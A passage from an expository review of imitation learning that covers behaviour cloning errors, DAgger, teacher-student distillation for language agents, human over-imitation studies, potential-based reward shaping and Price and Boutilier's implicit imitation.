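The result does not cover robots either, but for a different reason. A learner can match a discrete choice such as "left" exactly, but it can only approximate a joint angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that errors in this setting can grow exponentially with the length of the task. A deviation that grows by 5% at each step is about 130 times as large after 100 steps. Exponential growth can happen even in a stable system, where the effect of a small push dies away by itself, if the learner's policy is smooth, deterministic and based only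 on the current state.

In their proof, the demonstrations fit two possible systems that need different corrections, and any policy that imitates the expert well makes at least one of them unstable. When the system itself may be unstable, no method that learns only from the expert's ordinary demonstrations avoids this problem. But cloning works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's path.

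Demonstrations can cover a wider range of situations without an expert who answers questions. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, add random noise to the expert's movements during some demonstrations, so that the recording includes the expert's corrections. They prove that this prevents errors from growing exponentially. In a simulated humanoid, it was also more reliable than DAgger, which suffered from the poor attempts of the early policies. In stable systems, *action chunking* can be enough, without changing the demonstrations. The robot predicts a sequence of actions and carries out several before looking again, which gives it fewer chances to amplify its own errors.

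Park and Lee (2026), in *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?*, use no new demonstrations. During training, they add small errors to the robot's readings of its own position and require only the later part of its predicted movement to match the demonstration, so the network has to learn to return to the demonstrated movement. This made three types of policy more robust on 51 simulated manipulation tasks.

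Compounding errors seem to matter less in practice when there is more data. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to pick up a table leg and screw it in. With 100 demonstrations, the robot did best when it carried out four actions before looking again, a sign that its errors were compounding. With 200 or more, this effect was small. The main difficulty was then that people, like the expert that bumps once at B, act on things the policy cannot see in the last two camera frames, such as how long they have already paused.

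The team also tried three rounds of a DAgger variant, adding 40 expert corrections each round. The corrections mostly fixed plain failures such as missed insertions. Robots that had learned from a history-dependent expert still lined up the leg repeatedly without inserting it, because the corrections had the same hidden dependence on history. Zeng and colleagues infer the role of compounding errors from which number of actions between observations works best. This evidence is indirect, and most of it comes from this one task.

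DAgger is still used on real robots, partly because the learner can need the expert less as training goes on. In *Recova*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) run it at four robot stations, where an AI agent coordinates the attempts and recoveries and calls a person only when necessary. Over the training rounds, the robots succeeded more often with less human intervention.

### Language agents

Foster and colleagues' result may not apply to a language model that learns to fix software or use tools over many turns, even though the model makes discrete choices and trains with the log loss. The student is often much smaller than its teacher and may be unable to represent the teacher's policy.

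Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, trained students with 4 and 8 billion parameters on the outputs of a teacher with 30 billion. At each turn, either the student or the teacher is picked at random to act, with the teacher picked less often as training goes on. The student always trains on what the teacher would have done. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the smaller student solved 27.3% of the tasks and the larger solved 29.8%. On-policy distillation, the best of the other methods, which included cloning, scored 3.9 points lower for the smaller student and 3.6 lower for the larger. On 100 held-out tasks from the training collection, the smaller student solved only one more task than it did with on-policy distillation.

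Asking a teacher about every step has drawbacks here that it did not have in a kart race. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) notes that a wrong step can often be recognised only later, when a tool returns an error or the whole attempt fails, and that the teacher can be wrong too. In its method, the teacher reads the complete attempt and finds the first error. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) reviews other recent methods in which a teacher rewrites the student's faulty step, or continues from the student's position for one or a few steps.

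### People who copy useless steps

People also copy actions without regard to their purpose. In *Causal Knowledge and Imitation/Emulation Switching in Chimpanzees and Children* (2005), Horner and Whiten showed young chimpanzees and children aged three and four how to get a reward out of a box with a stick. Some of the steps, such as poking the stick into a hole in the top, did nothing to release the reward. Both species copied these steps when the box was opaque. When the box was transparent, so that the steps were visibly useless, the chimpanzees left them out but the children kept copying them.

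In *The Hidden Structure of Overimitation* (2007), Lyons, Young and Keil tried to stop children from copying unnecessary steps. They trained the children to point out silly steps and then told them to do only what was necessary, but the children still copied the unnecessary ones. *The direct perception hypothesis* describes an extreme case in which a three-year-old twisted a pin with no function 161 times after a demonstration.

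Psychologists call copying a demonstrator's useless steps *over-imitation*. For *Social Learning in the Real-World*, Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016) put a puzzle box in Edinburgh Zoo and had someone posing as a visitor open it with several useless steps. Most of the children and most of the adults who watched copied all of them. They didn't know they were in an experiment, so they weren't just trying to please an experimenter.

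Copying unnecessary steps may be adaptive because a novice does not know which steps are necessary. Copying a useless step wastes a few seconds, while leaving out a necessary one can lose the whole reward. If performing the step reduces the reward by 1 and failure reduces it by 20, copying is better on average whenever the chance that the step matters is above 5%. Much of what people learn from each other is also convention, where the way an action is done matters in itself. *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children's overimitation* lists learning technical skills, learning conventions and bonding with caregivers among the proposed functions, but warns that experiments differ too much in their tasks and scoring to support general conclusions.

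Not knowing which steps matter poorly explains why people copy useless steps on a transparent box, and it explains copying by adults even less well. If ignorance were the reason, people would copy less as they got better at judging causes, yet *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* reports that adults copy useless steps more faithfully than preschool children do. Lyons and colleagues propose that children automatically take an adult's deliberate actions to be causally necessary. If so, the copying is an error, although the tendency behind it could still be useful on average.

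A social motive would explain the rise with age better. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* (Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton, 2014) found such a rise among 94 children aged five to eight, and the older ones copied more from a live demonstrator than from a video. They also copied more when the demonstrator did not make eye contact, which counts against the idea that children copy because they think someone is teaching them. These findings suggest that people copy for social reasons as well as to get the reward, and those reasons may weaken once the expert is gone. They do not show that over-imitation evolved because it was beneficial.

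### When copied actions last

After the expert is removed, a copied policy works best if the environment does not change. DAgger, noisy demonstrations and falsified positions all widen the range of states in which the learner has learned what the expert would do, but the actions it learns are still the ones that were right during training.

The bounds assume that the learner starts where the expert started. In the example with 100 steps, a clone that doesn't recover and starts outside the recorded states can fail for all 100 steps instead of 37. Recording many laps along the same line doesn't protect against this, but wide coverage does if it includes the states that the learner's own mistakes lead to.

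A learner's ability to recover from a mistake depends partly on the task. In the kart game, a fall does little harm because the program puts the kart back in the middle of the track, where the expert's examples apply again. In a task without such a reset, the learner has to get back to familiar situations by itself, and it can practise this most safely while the expert is still there to correct it.

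## Learning values from the expert's choices

Unlike a clone, a value shaper has something to correct when a copied action stops paying, because each of the expert's choices changes the learner's own values. In the rule that Najar and colleagues fitted to people's choices,

Q(d) ← Q(d) + α_i [ 1 − Q(d) ]

d is the option the expert chose and α_i is the imitation rate. The learner updates its values from its own results in the same way:

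Q(c) ← Q(c) + α_p [ r − Q(c) ]

Here c is the option the learner chose, r is the outcome it received, and α_p is its private learning rate. A win in the task is worth 1 and a loss −1, so the first rule has the same form as the second with r = 1. Seeing the expert choose an option has the same kind of effect as choosing it and winning, although the learner never finds out whether the expert won.

The learner combines both kinds of evidence into a single number and keeps no record of how much of it came from the expert, so it can't subtract the expert's contribution later if the expert turns out to be a poor guide.

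### Three accounts of imitation

Najar and colleagues compared value shaping with two alternatives and a baseline model that ignored the demonstrator. Decision biasing, the rule behind the followers in the maze, influences the learner's next choice without changing its values. In *model-based imitation*, the learner infers a second set of values, the demonstrator's, and uses them in its decisions. This takes more computation, but the learner can stop using the demonstrator's values at any time. The team tested six versions of decision biasing, nine of model-based imitation, and two each of value shaping and the baseline, then compared the best version of each. The best version of value shaping also lowers the value of the option the demonstrator didn't choose.

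In two experiments by Najar and colleagues, participants chose repeatedly between two abstract symbols. The better one won 70% of the time in the first experiment, with 24 people, and 60% in the second, with 44. On other trials they saw another player choose between the same symbols, but not what the player won. They came in pairs and believed they were watching each other, but a computer generated the choices. A skilled demonstrator picked the better symbol 80% of the time and an unskilled one 20%. The researchers chose 20% rather than 50% because a demonstrator at 50% would have been erratic as well as bad.

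They also reanalysed data from 302 people in an earlier study, where the payoffs drifted over time. The demonstrators in that study were recordings of two real players, one of whom chose correctly about 84% of the time and the other about 60%.

| Experiment | Demonstrator | Best account | Estimated share of people it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (24 people, who saw both) | Skilled | Value shaping | 90% |
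| 1 | Unskilled | Ignoring the demonstrator | 100% |
| 2 (22 people) | Skilled | Value shaping | 100% |
| 2 (22 other people) | Unskilled | Ignoring the demonstrator | 63% |
| 3 (302 people) | Either | Value shaping | 53% |

The effect on performance was small. In the first experiment, people chose correctly 76% of the time with the skilled demonstrator and 73% with the unskilled one, a difference that could be chance. In the second, a skilled demonstrator raised accuracy by 5 percentage points compared with choosing alone, and an unskilled one lowered it by 4. The unskilled demonstrator therefore had some influence, even though the baseline described that group best. When the team allowed the imitation rate to be negative, value shaping described this group best too.

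In all three experiments, people gave their own results more weight than the demonstrator's choices. This is odd in the skilled condition, because in the first experiment a skilled choice indicated the better symbol 80% of the time, and a single win or loss only 70%. Participants did not know how skilled the demonstrator was, which may explain their caution. Najar and colleagues also suggest that people may overrate evidence they produce themselves.

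### How long a demonstration keeps its influence

Earlier experiments alternated one demonstration with one private choice, so they could not show whether a demonstration's influence lasted beyond the next choice. Najar and colleagues sometimes let several private choices follow a demonstration, and compared how often the first and second choices matched it. If a demonstration biases only the next choice, the second should match it less often than the first.

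Decision biasing predicted this fall, even in an improved version that pools several demonstrations, so it could not reproduce what people did. Value shaping and model-based imitation both predicted that the influence would carry over, and value shaping was slightly closer to the data. The test is therefore evidence against decision biasing, but the preference for value shaping over model-based imitation is based mainly on the overall fit.

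Participants made only two private choices in a row, usually with more demonstrations to come, so the result does not show what remains long after a demonstrator has left. They also had to select the demonstrated symbol themselves before they could continue, so part of the effect may come from making the choice rather than seeing it. *A Cognitive Computational Approach to Social and Collective Decision-Making* notes that models of interacting groups have so far assumed decision biasing, and calls for more evidence on which of the two mechanisms matters more.

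### Deciding whom to imitate

A learner that rewards itself for every observed choice needs protection against bad demonstrators. Najar and colleagues found that their model fitted the data better if the imitation rate changed with experience. The rate starts at zero, rises when the demonstrator picks the option the learner already prefers, and falls otherwise, so it drifts towards the share of choices on which the two agree.

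A learner who is right 75% of the time, with errors independent of the demonstrators', will agree with the skilled demonstrator on 65% of choices (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2) and with the unskilled one on 35%. A beginner who is right half the time will agree with each on 50% of choices and can't tell which is better. A learner who is usually wrong will trust the worse demonstrator. The rule works best for people who already know a good deal, so it is of limited use to a novice.

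In the third experiment, people imitated the better player more than the other only if they had seen the two players' intelligence scores. Without the scores, the gap in skill was apparently too small to notice. Learners can also judge whom to copy by whether copying has led to rewards. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* (Schultner, Molleman and Lindström, 2025) reports six experiments with 1,941 people, who adjusted whom and what they copied according to the rewards they had experienced. This method needs rewards that the learner can see, but no prior knowledge of the task.

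### Whether the choice is really a reward

If agreeing with others is rewarding in itself, it should make other things present at the time more attractive, as money does. Mauter and Liljeholm tested this in *Reward and Imitation in Social Conformity* (2026) with 359 people in groups of three. Each person chose between two shapes, then saw the payoffs of both and what the other two had chosen. The background colour depended on whether the person had won and how many of the others had agreed.

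People were more likely to stay with a losing shape if both others had chosen it too. But they did not come to prefer the colours that went with agreement. They did come to prefer colours that went with winning money, though not in every condition. The best-fitting model kept the tendency to copy separate from the value of the money, and adding a social reward did not improve it.

The other players were not experts, and copying them could not help because both shapes had the same average payoff. The study is therefore more about conformity than about learning from an expert. It is still a reason to read the 1 in Najar and colleagues' rule as a convenient way to store a preference rather than as evidence that imitation is pleasant. The way a learner stores a preference also affects how the learner loses that preference.

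### Unlearning a bonus

Suppose a learner believes that option A is worth 75 and option B is worth 50. It always takes the option with the higher value, and its learning rate is 0.1. After the expert leaves, A drops to 25. The first disappointing try lowers A's value from 75 to 70, and the second lowers it to 65.5. After n tries it is

25 + 50 × 0.9ⁿ

which first falls below 50 at n = 7, and the learner switches to B.

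If the expert's choices have left a bonus of 10 on A, A's value starts at 85 and the learner needs 9 tries. With a bonus of 50, the value starts at 125 and the learner needs 14 tries. Each try of A earns 25 less than B would have.

| Bonus on A | Tries of A, bonus stored once in the value | Reward lost | Tries of A, bonus received again at every try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 175 | 7 |
| 10 | 9 | 225 | 12 |
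| 50 | 14 | 350 | Never switches |

A stored bonus delays the switch less than its size suggests. The excess over A's true value halves about every 6.6 tries, so even a bonus that doubles the excess delays the switch by only about 6.6 more tries. If the learner instead receives a bonus of 50 at every try, A feels worth 75 however often the learner tries it, and B never looks better. The same could happen if people keep a separate tally for copying, as in Mauter and Liljeholm's model, and only further observations of other people change that tally.

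Najar and colleagues' rule has a ceiling that keeps the excess small. The learners that used value shaping in the maze had no such ceiling, and Keßler and colleagues note that the boosted values could mislead these learners after the rewards changed places.

The example also depends on the learner trying A. A learner that values an option too highly will try it and discover the error, but a learner that values an option too little will avoid it and keep the error. If A had stayed at 75 and B had risen to 100, this learner would never have tried B, with or without a bonus.

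### A bonus that cancels out

A bonus given at every repetition can prolong a bad choice, and in a task with several steps it can also make the learner repeat the same moves forever. On the six-square grid, suppose the learner gets an extra 3 whenever it moves up from D, as the expert did. Each trip up and back down loses 2 and gains 3, for a net gain of 1. If there is no limit on the number of moves, the learner does best by going back and forth forever and never collecting the 10.

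Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), quoted in Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids the problem. Each state s gets a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and the learner receives

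F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the ordinary reward when it moves from s to s′. Moving to a state with a higher potential earns a bonus, and moving back costs the same amount again, apart from discounting.

The expert's values are a natural choice of potential. On the grid, with γ = 1, they are 8 for D, 9 for A, 10 for B and 7 for E. The search ends at C and F, so their potential is 0.

| Move | Ordinary reward | Shaping reward | Total |
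|---|---|---|---|
| D to A | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| A to B | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| B to C | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| A back to D | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| D to E | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| E to F | 4 | −7 | −3 |

Every move on the best route now has a total reward of 0, and every mistake has a negative total equal to what it loses in the long run. The learner no longer has to wait for the value of the 10 to spread back from C, because it can tell immediately from each move's total whether the move was good. The round trip between D and A still totals -2, as it did without shaping.

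The best policy stays the best because the shaping rewards on any route cancel in pairs. Each potential along the way comes in once with a plus sign, on arrival, and once with a minus sign, on departure. After T moves, what remains of the discounted sum is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is 0 wherever an episode can end, this is −Φ(s₀), whatever the learner did in between. In every state, then,

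Q_shaped(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The subtraction is the same for every action, so it can't change which action is best. Even if the expert's values are wrong, a learner that explores enough will still find the best policy, although it may take longer. Ng and colleagues proved that any other kind of bonus on transitions changes the best policy in some problems.

The requirement that the potential be zero in final states is easy to overlook, but breaking it can change which route the learner prefers. If we give F a potential of 10 and leave C at 0, going right twice from D totals 5 (3 in ordinary rewards, plus 10 − 8), while the route to C still totals 0, so the learner will choose the small reward. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a learned potential may not be zero in final states, so the designer has to set it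 to zero explicitly.

### The same thing as a head start

Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003), showed that this shaping has the same effect as changing the learner's starting values. Suppose one learner starts at Q₀(s, a) and receives the shaping rewards, while another starts at Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives only the ordinary ones. If both have the same experiences, each update changes both learners' values by the same amount.

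Suppose α = ½ and the first learner starts at 0 everywhere on the grid. Moving right from D changes its value for that move by ½ × (−1 + 7 − 8) = −1. The second learner starts at 8 for the same move and compares it with −1 + 7 = 6, so its value also changes by −1, from 8 to 7. The two learners' values for any action in a state always differ by Φ(s), so a rule that chooses by comparing values, such as softmax or always taking the highest, makes both learners behave the same way.

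The learner's own experience gradually replaces the expert values passed on in this way. How quickly this happens can depend on whether those values start too high or too low. Wiewiora cites results on tasks in which the learner must find a goal. If the starting values are too low, finding the goal can take a time that grows exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they are too high and the environment is deterministic, the time grows only polynomially. So values that are too high are safer than values that are too low, for the same reason that the learner above unlearned A but never discovered B.

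The equivalence requires a table of values and a potential that does not change. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that if the potential changes over time, the best policy stays the same, but no choice of starting values reproduces the learning process. Bahrpeyma also cites experiments by Müller and Kudenko with neural networks, in which adding a constant to every potential measurably changed how well shaping worked, although in theory it should make no difference.

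A potential that depends only on the state also can't represent a single choice, such as the one between A and B. Both options start from the same state and end the episode, so both lose the same Φ, and the expert's preference for A disappears from the comparison. A potential can also depend on the action, but the learner must then correct for it when choosing, as *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* explains. Value shaping in the maze did not include this correction.

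### Passing a value function from teacher to student

Kwon, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning*, applied potential-based shaping to language models. Their student learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which people preferred. These pairs show which response is better but not by how much, so the team added a signal from a larger teacher that had trained on the same kind of comparisons. They computed the teacher's value for an unfinished response from the scores it gives to every possible next token:

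V(s) = β log Σ exp( Q(s, a) / β )

This value is high when the text could continue well in many ways. A student with 1 billion parameters scored 3.97 on MT-Bench, a test of answer quality, when trained with a teacher of 8 billion parameters, and 3.70 without the teacher. The teacher scored 5.74. When the team instead used signals that depend on the chosen token, such as the teacher's log probability for it, the student scored 3.43 and 3.61.

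Kwon and colleagues say their method leaves the best policy unchanged, but that guarantee does not seem to apply. Over a whole response, the shaping rewards add up to the teacher's value at the end minus its value at the prompt. Both responses in a pair share the prompt, so only the difference between their final values affects the comparison. If the final values were zero, the teacher would have no effect on training. The teacher's signal therefore comes from the final value, which the theorem requires to be the same for every response. The better scores suggest that the teacher's final values carry useful information. They do not show that the student is safe from a bad teacher, and the team did not test weak or mismatched teachers.

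There is little evidence that the student learned the teacher's values themselves. Its value function was only slightly closer to the teacher's than that of a student trained without the teacher (a divergence of 1.202 compared with 1.245). Another signal that depended only on the state scored 3.45, no better than the signals that depended on the token.

Other recent methods use a value function during training but do not pass the teacher's value function to the student. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) gives more weight to copying the teacher's actions that led to high returns. The student learns a better selection of actions but has no values to correct. *MA-FPPO* (2026) uses value estimates from recorded data to steer the student towards better actions while it imitates the teacher, then uses a separate *critic*, a network that estimates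 values, for later training.

One reason to replace the teacher's critic is that a value function depends on the policy as well as the environment. On the grid, the expert's value for E is 7 because the expert would turn back. A student that takes the small reward at E will get only 4, so for this student, the expert's values overestimate the return from going right from D by 3. *GuideWalk* (2026) addresses this in humanoid robots by training the student's critic on returns from the student's own attempts while the student is still imitating the teacher. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) applies the same reasoning to actions, weighting each of the teacher's suggestions by its effect on the student's expected reward.

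A student can also keep the teacher's values and gradually reduce their influence. In *RLAF* (2025), the student mixes the teacher's average value for reaching each subgoal with its own experience. After the student has reached a subgoal n times, the teacher's weight is ρⁿ, so with ρ = 0.8 it falls to 11% after ten visits. *CADENT* (2026) combines the teacher's policy with the teacher's values for completing stages of a task, and also ties the student's reliance on them to experience. A weight that depends on visits falls equally fast whether the teacher was right or wrong, so it limits the harm from outdated values without detecting them.

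### Whether values outlast copied actions

In one sense, copied actions last longer than learned values, because a clone that receives no further training will repeat its action forever, even after that action stops being rewarded. The advantage of values is that the learner can correct them and switch to another action after 7 or 14 tries.

Most of the evidence that the learned values also stay useful comes from settings where the rewards did not change. The model-free value shaper kept its score after the expert left, but the maze had stayed the same. Even in that maze, the model-based follower was slightly ahead of both value shapers by the end. Keßler and colleagues attribute this to the follower replanning better once it was no longer drawn towards the expert.

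In Najar and colleagues' third experiment, value shaping described people best while the payoffs drifted. The demonstrators were playing with the same drifting payoffs, so their latest choices kept updating the learner's values. After the demonstrators are removed, only the learner's own tries can update those values, so the experiment doesn't extend the claim to changing rewards.

An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by letting people learn beside a skilled demonstrator, removing the demonstrator, and then lowering the reward for the option the demonstrator favoured. A comparison group would learn alone to the same level. If demonstrations only bias the next decision, both groups should switch to another option equally fast. If demonstrations add a lasting bonus to the same value that rewards update, the group that had a demonstrator should need a few more tries to switch.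 If people store what they learned by copying separately from what they learned from reward, some of that group may not switch at all.

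## Learning how the world works by watching the expert

An expert's path through a maze is also evidence about the maze. If the expert moves from one square to the next, there is no wall between them, whatever its reason for moving. The novices in Keßler and colleagues' study did not use this evidence, because even the model-based ones built their maps only from their own moves.

In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation* (2011, first published in 2003), Price and Boutilier developed *implicit imitation*, in which the learner sees the expert's state at every step but not its actions. The learner adds the moves it observes between states to its own world model and plans with its own rewards, so it does not have to repeat the expert's route. Price and Boutilier assume that the learner knows these rewards in advance.

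### The expert's moves as an extra option

The learner keeps one set of counts for the results of its own actions and another for the expert's moves. Dividing the number of times the expert went from s to s′ by the number of times it left s gives an estimate, P_exp(s′ | s). The learner then treats "do whatever the expert does here" as one more option when it works out the value of a state:

V(s) = R(s) + γ max { maxₐ Σ P_own(s′ | s, a) V(s′), Σ P_exp(s′ | s) V(s′) }

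In this equation, called the *augmented Bellman equation*, R(s) is the learner's own reward in state s, and both sums run over the possible next states s′. If the learner can do everything the expert does, the extra term is redundant in the long run, because the expert's move is one of the learner's own actions. The term helps a great deal early in training, because the learner has spread its experience over many states and several actions in each, while the expert has repeated the same few moves.

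Suppose a learner has not yet moved on the six-square grid, so it expects the same mix of results from each of its four actions. It knows that C gives a reward of 10 and F a reward of 4, and it has watched the expert walk from D through A and B to C several times. From the expert's moves, it calculates a value of 10 for B, −1 + 10 = 9 for A and 8 for D. (Rewards on the grid come with the move, so here they go inside the sums.) The learner has these correct values before its first step, whereas a model-free learner would have to walk the route several times to get them.

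The learner still has no policy, because it doesn't know which action leads from D to A. It usually picks the action whose results so far most resemble the expert's move, and sometimes acts at random. It therefore has to identify one action out of four on each of three squares, which is easier than finding the reward by wandering.

Watching an expert can greatly shorten learning in a bigger maze. Price and Boutilier built a 25 × 25 maze with 286 obstacles and a shortest path of 133 steps. A learner that watched an expert had reliable values after about 20,000 steps, while an otherwise identical learner without an expert needed about 200,000.

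### When to ignore the expert

The extra term can mislead a learner about places the expert rarely visits. Before it has any observations, the learner assumes the expert's move there could lead to any neighbouring square, including ones nobody can reach. Price and Boutilier therefore have the learner subtract a penalty for uncertainty from both estimates and then use the higher one.

They tested this in a maze where valuable squares were completely walled off and the expert never went near them. Without the penalty, the learner consistently got stuck beside the walls, acting as if the expert knew a way in. With the penalty, the learner always escaped and did only slightly worse than a learner that had no expert.

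A different problem arises when the expert can do something the learner can't. The learner may be right that the expert moves from one square to another but wrong to expect that it can do the same, and more watching won't correct this mistake. Price and Boutilier add a *feasibility test*, which compares the expert's move with everything the learner's own actions have done in that state. If none of them matches, the learner stops treating the expert's move as an option there.

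In one experiment, the expert moved in the four compass directions, while the learners could only move north, south, north-east and south-west. The learner without the test often got stuck trying to copy moves it couldn't make, and in the long run it did worse than a learner with no expert. The learner with the test reached its best performance sooner than both of the others.

### A new goal

The learner calculates values from its own rewards, so the expert can have a different goal. In another of Price and Boutilier's mazes, the expert had a different start and goal, but its path ran through a shortcut that was also useful to the learner. Squares along the shortcut sent any agent that touched them back to the start, so learners usually found a long, safe route first. The learner that had watched the expert then discovered the shortcut and reached its goal almost twice as often.

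For the same reason, the learner can replan when rewards change after the expert leaves, but only with the squares it knows about. If C and F swap rewards on the grid, the new best route runs through E to F. The expert never went that way, so the learner's map has a gap there.

The expert's route can also distract a learner that needs a different one. Price and Boutilier tested this in mazes with a series of loops, where the expert's rewards favoured one side of each loop and the learner's favoured the other. The longer the loops, the more the learner had to explore to find its own best route instead of following the expert's.

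### A new wall

A changed layout is harder to handle because it makes the learner's observations of the expert wrong. Suppose the wall on the grid again moves to between A and B, opening a passage from E to B. The learner has seen the expert walk from A to B many times, and after the expert is gone, no new observation of the expert can contradict this. Without the feasibility test, A keeps its value of 9 however often the learner bumps into the wall, whereas a copied value would at least fall.

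With the test, the learner eventually drops the impossible move. But that move was its only connection between A and the 10, so the values of A and D fall sharply and the learner loses its reason to search nearby. Its own model may contain a detour that keeps the value high, but only if it has already explored around the obstacle.

In Price and Boutilier's remedy, the learner looks for a detour before it gives up on the expert's route. It takes short random walks from the blocked square to try to rejoin the route further along. If the detour can be at most k moves long, each walk lasts k² steps, and the learner stops searching after a fixed number of attempts. On the grid, the detour around the new wall is A, D, E, B, which takes three moves. A learner with k = 3 can therefore find it, after which A is worth 7 and D is worth 8 again.

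One test of the search used a river three squares wide, with a penalty of 0.2 for each step in the water and a reward of 1 on the other side. The expert crossed it with a move the learners did not have. The learner that only tested feasibility gave up and avoided the river from then on. The one that also searched for a detour lost reward for a while, but then found a crossing and quickly learned the best route. A learner with no expert found the goal in only one of ten runs.

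A change that opens a better route can be harder to notice than one that blocks the old route. Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, tested this with agents that had learned on their own to cross a grid containing lava. DreamerV2, which trains its policy inside a learned neural world model, adapted faster than a model-free agent when harmless lava became dangerous. But when dangerous lava became harmless, only the model-free agent found the new shortcut. These results come from only three runs each, but the difficulty is general, because the old route still works and an agent that has stopped exploring gets no sign that anything has changed.

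### The expert's narrow path

A good expert makes few mistakes and seldom goes anywhere unnecessary, so it shows the learner little of the world. The grid has four squares to move from and four actions on each, which makes 16 combinations. The expert's route demonstrates three of them. If the learner watches the same route a hundred more times, it becomes surer about those three but learns nothing about the other 13.

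Price and Boutilier divide the states that matter for a task into three regions. In the *explored* region, the learner has reliable knowledge of its own actions. In the *augmented* region, it has better value estimates from watching the expert, but it still has to find out which actions to use. In the *blind* region, it has neither kind of information. A learner that makes a wrong move in the augmented region may land in the blind region, where it does no better than a learner without an expert.

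They found that experts gave broader guidance when they acted somewhat randomly or when the environment was moderately random, because they visited more of the maze. They also cite work by Sammut and colleagues on behavioural cloning, in which highly trained experts produced less reliable clones than experts who made more mistakes. The most efficient expert may therefore not be the most useful one to watch if the learner will later have to manage alone.

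Poor coverage can do more harm in a neural network than in a table of counts. A learner using a table can recognise when nobody has made a move, because the table has no entry for it. A network makes a prediction for every move, and if it was trained only on expert data, it may predict the expert's next state whatever the action. Balloch describes this as a risk for robots that learn a world model from demonstrations, since the demonstrations contain almost no poor actions and a new policy will take many.

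Balloch's remedy was to add recordings of random behaviour to 50 expert demonstrations for each of 90 pick-and-place tasks. Random movements cover only a tiny part of what a robot arm can do, but they cover the area around the starting position, where an untrained policy makes most of its early mistakes. These recordings show what happens after a bad move, whereas the noisy demonstrations used in cloning show how the expert corrects it.

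### Carrying over only part of an agent

Suppose a network has learned the grid only from the expert's route and predicts that every action at D leads to A. A copied policy can still use this model safely, because it always goes up at D, and the model predicts that move correctly. A new policy trained inside the model gets the same result from all four actions at D, so its training doesn't favour any of them, even though the model makes no errors on the expert's own moves.

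How useful a world model is can therefore depend on which other parts of the agent come with it. Walker, Vértes and colleagues (2023) examined this in *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer* by carrying over some parts of a trained agent and resetting others to random weights. Their agent was a version of MuZero, which plans by searching through a learned model. It first explored without a task, rewarded only for reaching unfamiliar states, and then trained on tasks with ordinary rewards. Walker and colleagues compared it with a model-free agent built from the same components.

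Agents that were model-based in both phases did best. The policy and the dynamics model from the first phase both contributed, so neither could fully replace the other. Being model-based helped more when the tasks took place in the environment where the model had trained, such as a desk with the same objects, than when a robot arm had to work with new objects.

These agents learned without an expert. A curious agent deliberately visits unfamiliar states, so its model covers far more than an expert's route would. Its value estimates also predicted how much novelty it would find, so discarding them is weak evidence about whether an expert's values are worth keeping. The results do support keeping a policy together with the model it trained with. The case for doing so may be even stronger when the model is learned from an expert, because the expert's policy stays where the model is accurate.

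### Predicting rewards and maximising them

A learner can also keep something more abstract than a map, namely which situations it can treat as the same. Lehnert, Littman and Frank (2020), in *Reward-predictive representations generalize across tasks in reinforcement learning*, compared two ways of grouping states. A *reward-maximising* grouping keeps only the distinctions needed to act well in the current task. A *reward-predictive* one keeps enough to predict the rewards that follow any sequence of actions. If φ(s) is the group that contains state s, it must satisfy

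E[ r₁, …, r_t | s, a₁, …, a_t ] = E[ r₁, …, r_t | φ(s), a₁, …, a_t ]

for every starting state and every sequence of actions.

In one example, an agent moves around a 3 × 3 grid and gets a reward for entering the right-hand column. Always going right is the best policy, so a reward-maximising grouping can merge all nine squares into one. A reward-predictive grouping merges only the squares within each column, because the next reward depends on which column the agent is in. If the reward then moves to another column and a barrier changes place, the three columns are still the right groups. The agent has to learn new rewards and transitions, but only for three groups. The single merged group is now useless, because the agent can't tell from it whether to go left or right.

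The same thing can happen on the six-square grid if the learner groups squares by the expert's actions. The expert goes right at both A and B, so the learner may treat them as one square. After the rewards swap, the best move is down at A and left at B, so a learner that can't tell them apart has no single action that works for both.

Lehnert and colleagues tested all 21,147 ways of grouping nine states. On one task, they selected the 5% of groupings that best predicted rewards and the 5% that earned the most reward. They then tried both sets on tasks with different rewards and transitions, where the groupings selected for predicting rewards earned more.

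They then gave learning agents a series of five mazes in which each state included an irrelevant detail, such as whether the square was light or dark. The reward-predictive agent learned to ignore lighting in one maze and reused that grouping of states in the maze's mirror image, where the best action differed on every square. The reward-maximising agent reused a grouping only when an identical task was repeated. Reusing successor features, a generalisation of the successor representation, slowed learning across the series because they depend on the old policy and transitions.

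A reward-predictive grouping helps only if the tasks share a structure. Grouping by columns doesn't help in a world arranged in rows, and an agent that meets both kinds of world needs to keep more than one grouping and work out which applies. These agents also learned from their own experience, not from an expert. An expert's route alone would rarely reveal a good grouping, because predicting the results of *any* sequence of actions requires experience of more states and actions than the route covers.

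### World knowledge that a policy does not use

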